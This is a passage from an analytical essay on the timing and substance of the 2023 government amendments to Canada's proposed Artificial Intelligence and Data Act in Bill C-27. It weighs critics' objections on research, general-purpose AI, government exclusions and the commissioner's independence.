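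Champagne replied with a letter describing the changes. The best evidence for its date is a follow-up letter from ISED (2023), in which he gave it as 3 October, though Walsh, of Gowling WLG, gives 4 October and Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) gives 5 October. In the follow-up, Champagne also said he had told MPs in the October letter that ISED and the Department of Justice were still drafting the amendments.

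MPs tried again on 17 October, when ISED officials appeared. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *INDU Committee Meeting* records one motion that would have summoned the deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, and ordered the draft text of every amendment Champagne had discussed. The committee eventually settled for the wording of the privacy amendments alone, due on 20 October. Champagne met that deadline but warned that government lawyers had not finished their review.

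In his November covering letter, Champagne wrote that the committee had been willing to wait for the AIDA wording until the hearings on AIDA began. MPs therefore share some responsibility for the gap in late October. But the hearings started without the text. Champagne sent it on 28 November, the day Sookman testified, and Sookman later wrote that many other AIDA witnesses had also appeared too early to see it.

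### What Fraser had in front of him

Fraser testified on 24 October, three weeks after the October letter and four days after the wording of the privacy amendments appeared. The wording of the AIDA amendments followed five weeks after his testimony. He asked for changes to AIDA but did not mention the ones Champagne had promised.

Therrien, on the same panel, had read the wording of the privacy amendments and could assess it clause by clause, which no one on the panel could do for AIDA. He approved of the changes to the preamble and the purpose clause. But he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the clauses on appropriate uses of data and on fines also had to change, or a company could violate the fundamental right to privacy without paying a penalty. He also thought the new wording on children might be too narrow, and suggested "the best interest of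 the child" instead.

Fraser could still have responded to the October letter. Sookman's *Government proposals to amend AIDA* (2023), published on 12 November, critiqued the proposals based on Champagne's description. Sookman found them helpful but thought they left many fundamental criticisms unanswered, including how much risk would make a system high-impact. Fasken's *Bill C-27 Federal Government Releases Amendments to Canada's Proposed AI Law* (2023) found the November text consistent with Champagne's description. Fraser's hearing was mostly about privacy, though, so he had little time to discuss AIDA.

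### What the November text changed

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) combines the old and new versions of AIDA in one document. The main differences follow.

| Subject | Bill as tabled in 2022 | November text |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Regulations would set the criteria | A schedule lists seven classes of use, which cabinet could change |
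| General-purpose systems | No separate rules | Separate duties before release and during operation |
| Supply chain | The same definition of a "responsible" person covers designers, developers, suppliers and operators | Separate duties for suppliers of models, suppliers of systems and operators |
| Enforcement | The minister demands records and orders audits | The commissioner demands documents and conducts or orders audits, while the minister can order fixes and shutdowns |

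The seven classes cover AI used in employment decisions, decisions about services to individuals, biometric identification and assessment, online content moderation and ranking, health care and emergency services, court and tribunal decisions, and policing. Before changing the list, cabinet would have had to consider how severe the possible harm was, who might suffer it, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

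Software that ranks job applicants shows how the supply-chain rules would have worked. A company supplying the underlying machine learning model would have had to take measures concerning its training data and biased output, and prepare a model card, which describes the model for the next company in the chain. The software company would have had to assess foreseeable harms, test its safeguards and write a manual. An employer running the software would have needed human oversight and a way for users to give feedback. If the software caused serious harm, the employer would have had to report to the commissioner and stop using the software until better safeguards were in place.

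According to the guide ISED (2023) sent with the amendments, developers had told the department that they feared being held accountable for what happened after deployment. The new rules addressed that concern better than the 2022 bill did. A new section 6 also required any AI system that a person could mistake for a human to identify itself as AI, even if it was not high-impact.

Sookman called the factors for adding new classes "a significant improvement", but he thought the initial list was far too broad. A system could fall into a class without posing a particular level of risk. For instance, the class on services included AI that sets their price or decides who gets them first. Read literally, that covers AI that manages a restaurant's waiting list as well as a bank's lending software.

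ISED answered that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use would need very little mitigation. Sookman objected that the guide had no legal force. The text itself did require some proportionality, since a company's written accountability framework had to reflect the company's size and its system's risks. Most other details still depended on regulations. Companies would have had a much better idea of whether AIDA applied to them, but not of exactly what it required.

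### Research before and after the amendments

Fraser repeated his objection to regulating research in the 2025 article for McInnes Cooper, where he and Dykema wrote that AIDA, as drafted, covered "the most basic research and development".

That was a reasonable reading of the 2022 bill. The bill applied to "regulated activities" in international or interprovincial trade, which included "designing, developing or making available for use an artificial intelligence system". Processing data to design a system also counted, so a company could have had duties long before it had a product.

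The November text deleted this definition. Under a new section 5.1, the regulatory part of AIDA would apply only to systems and models "made available in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", and to the operation of systems used in such trade. ISED explained that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development. This was most of what Fraser had requested five weeks earlier, although nothing in the letter connects the change to his testimony. ISED presented the change as a way to match the EU's approach.

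Some burdens on research would have remained. A company planning to release a high-impact system would have had to keep records of the data and processes used to develop it, which in practice meant starting during development. Section 5.1 also did not affect AIDA's criminal offences, so a laboratory could still have committed one by building AI with unlawfully obtained personal information.

Sookman thought the new rules on machine learning models would still cover researchers and open-source developers. They might have covered some, but the duties applied only to models made available for incorporation into a high-impact system. A professor could have trained a model and published a paper about it without taking on any duties under these rules, but might have had to prepare a model card and keep records after supplying the model to a company making hiring software. Fraser and Dykema wanted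 any rules on research to have "a light touch", and the November text came much closer to that than their article suggests.

### Was general-purpose AI "automatically high-risk"?

Fraser and Dykema also wrote that AIDA was out of step with other countries in "deeming generative, general purpose AI products as automatically 'high-risk'". The 2022 bill had no rules specific to such products, so this objection must be to the amendments. They therefore seem to be judging the amended version on general-purpose AI but the original version on research.

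The objection is also wrong about how the November text classified these systems. The text defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some its developers had not foreseen. Such a system would have been high-impact only if at least one of its intended uses fell into a listed class. A chatbot intended for general conversation, for example, would not have been high-impact unless it was marketed for a listed use such as screening job applicants. In October, according to Bennett Jones' *Minister of Innovation Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*, Champagne had already written that general-purpose systems could be regulated as high-impact, but that stakeholders saw them as distinct and in need of their own rules.

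Under the minister's amendments, a company releasing a general-purpose system would first have had to assess foreseeable harms, establish and test safeguards, build in human oversight and keep records, much as it would for a high-impact system. It would also have needed a qualified third party to assess its compliance, which the rules for releasing high-impact systems did not require. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make its best efforts to let the public identify the output as AI-generated.

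None of these duties depended on how powerful or dangerous the system was. Sookman argued that the definition could cover translation services, speech recognition and AI-powered search engines as well as large language models. He contrasted this with the political agreement the EU had just reached on its AI Act, which reserved the heaviest duties for models posing "systemic" risks. Initially, these would be models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Other general-purpose models would face lighter duties, mainly on transparency and copyright.

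Fraser and Dykema had a good point about the weight of the rules, even though they misdescribed the category. Their broader complaint about harmonization is also partly right. ISED had moved AIDA's definition of an AI system towards the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and borrowed other features from the EU. But the text did not recognize compliance with foreign rules, although Fraser had asked for this in October. It also regulated content moderation, which the EU's AI Act did not do, according to Sookman.

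### Government and the commissioner

The amendments kept the exclusion of federal government institutions. ISED defended the exclusion by pointing out that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms already binds government and that federal institutions must follow a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions.

ISED did try to reach some government uses through suppliers, which is why the schedule included courts and policing. If a company sold a facial recognition system to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), it might have had to assess the system's risks and explain how to use it properly. The RCMP would have had no duties under AIDA, and the Act would not have covered systems it built for its own use. Regulating suppliers does little to address Fraser's concern about the state's power over people who cannot take their business elsewhere, because the state decides how to use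 a system after buying it.

The November amendments would have given the commissioner the minister's powers to demand records and order audits, along with new powers to enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems. If the minister requested an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and give written reasons.

The commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, which also promotes the AI industry. If no one held the post, the minister would have exercised its powers. ISED said the changes would let the commissioner carry out key functions independently, but Sookman thought they did nothing to make the office independent of the department. He went further than Fraser and Dykema, arguing that existing regulators such as Health Canada and the Canadian Human Rights Commission should oversee AI in their own fields.

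Fraser and Dykema wanted an independent officer of Parliament, and the amendments fell short of that. However, the Commissioner of Competition, one of the models they cite, is a poor fit because the commissioner is not an officer of Parliament and the Competition Bureau is part of ISED. Legal safeguards can give an official some independence within a department, but the November text offered few of them.

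### How late was the wording?

Governments often amend their bills in committee, and critics of AIDA had been asking for changes since 2022. Champagne wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity. It would be unfair to condemn him both for ignoring his critics and for changing the bill in response to them.

The text was early by the usual practice that he and Lightbound had described. Clause-by-clause review began on 8 April 2024, 19 weeks after the committee received the text. If Champagne had waited until then, no witness would have seen the wording. Instead, the committee heard witnesses for another 11 weeks, a period that included the winter break, and Champagne offered to send officials back to explain the technical details.

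Champagne called the amendments "substantial and interlinked" and asked MPs to review them as a whole. Sookman wrote that they contained many requirements "never even hinted at" when the government tabled AIDA. The committee was then about halfway through its hearings, he said, and he doubted that it could study the new version properly in the time left. Written comments were still arriving after the hearings ended. A brief listed in Canada Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), apparently from an industry group, is dated 1 March, about two weeks after the last witness testified. It objected to the class on services, which Sookman had also identified as a problem.

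ISED argued that countries had not yet agreed on key concepts in AI regulation when it tabled the bill in June 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, which helps explain why the rules on general-purpose systems arrived late. ISED had less excuse for taking so long to list high-impact uses such as hiring and policing, because it had already given examples in its companion document before the House voted at second reading. If it had published a draft schedule by then, MPs could have debated AIDA's scope before approving it in principle, and every committee witness would have had something specific to criticize.

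Waiting longer might have produced better rules in other respects. Sookman warned that ISED could have "jumped the gun" by trying to match an EU law whose wording was not yet final. He wanted more time for study, but Champagne told the committee that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now". MPs did not rush, and the bill died in committee.
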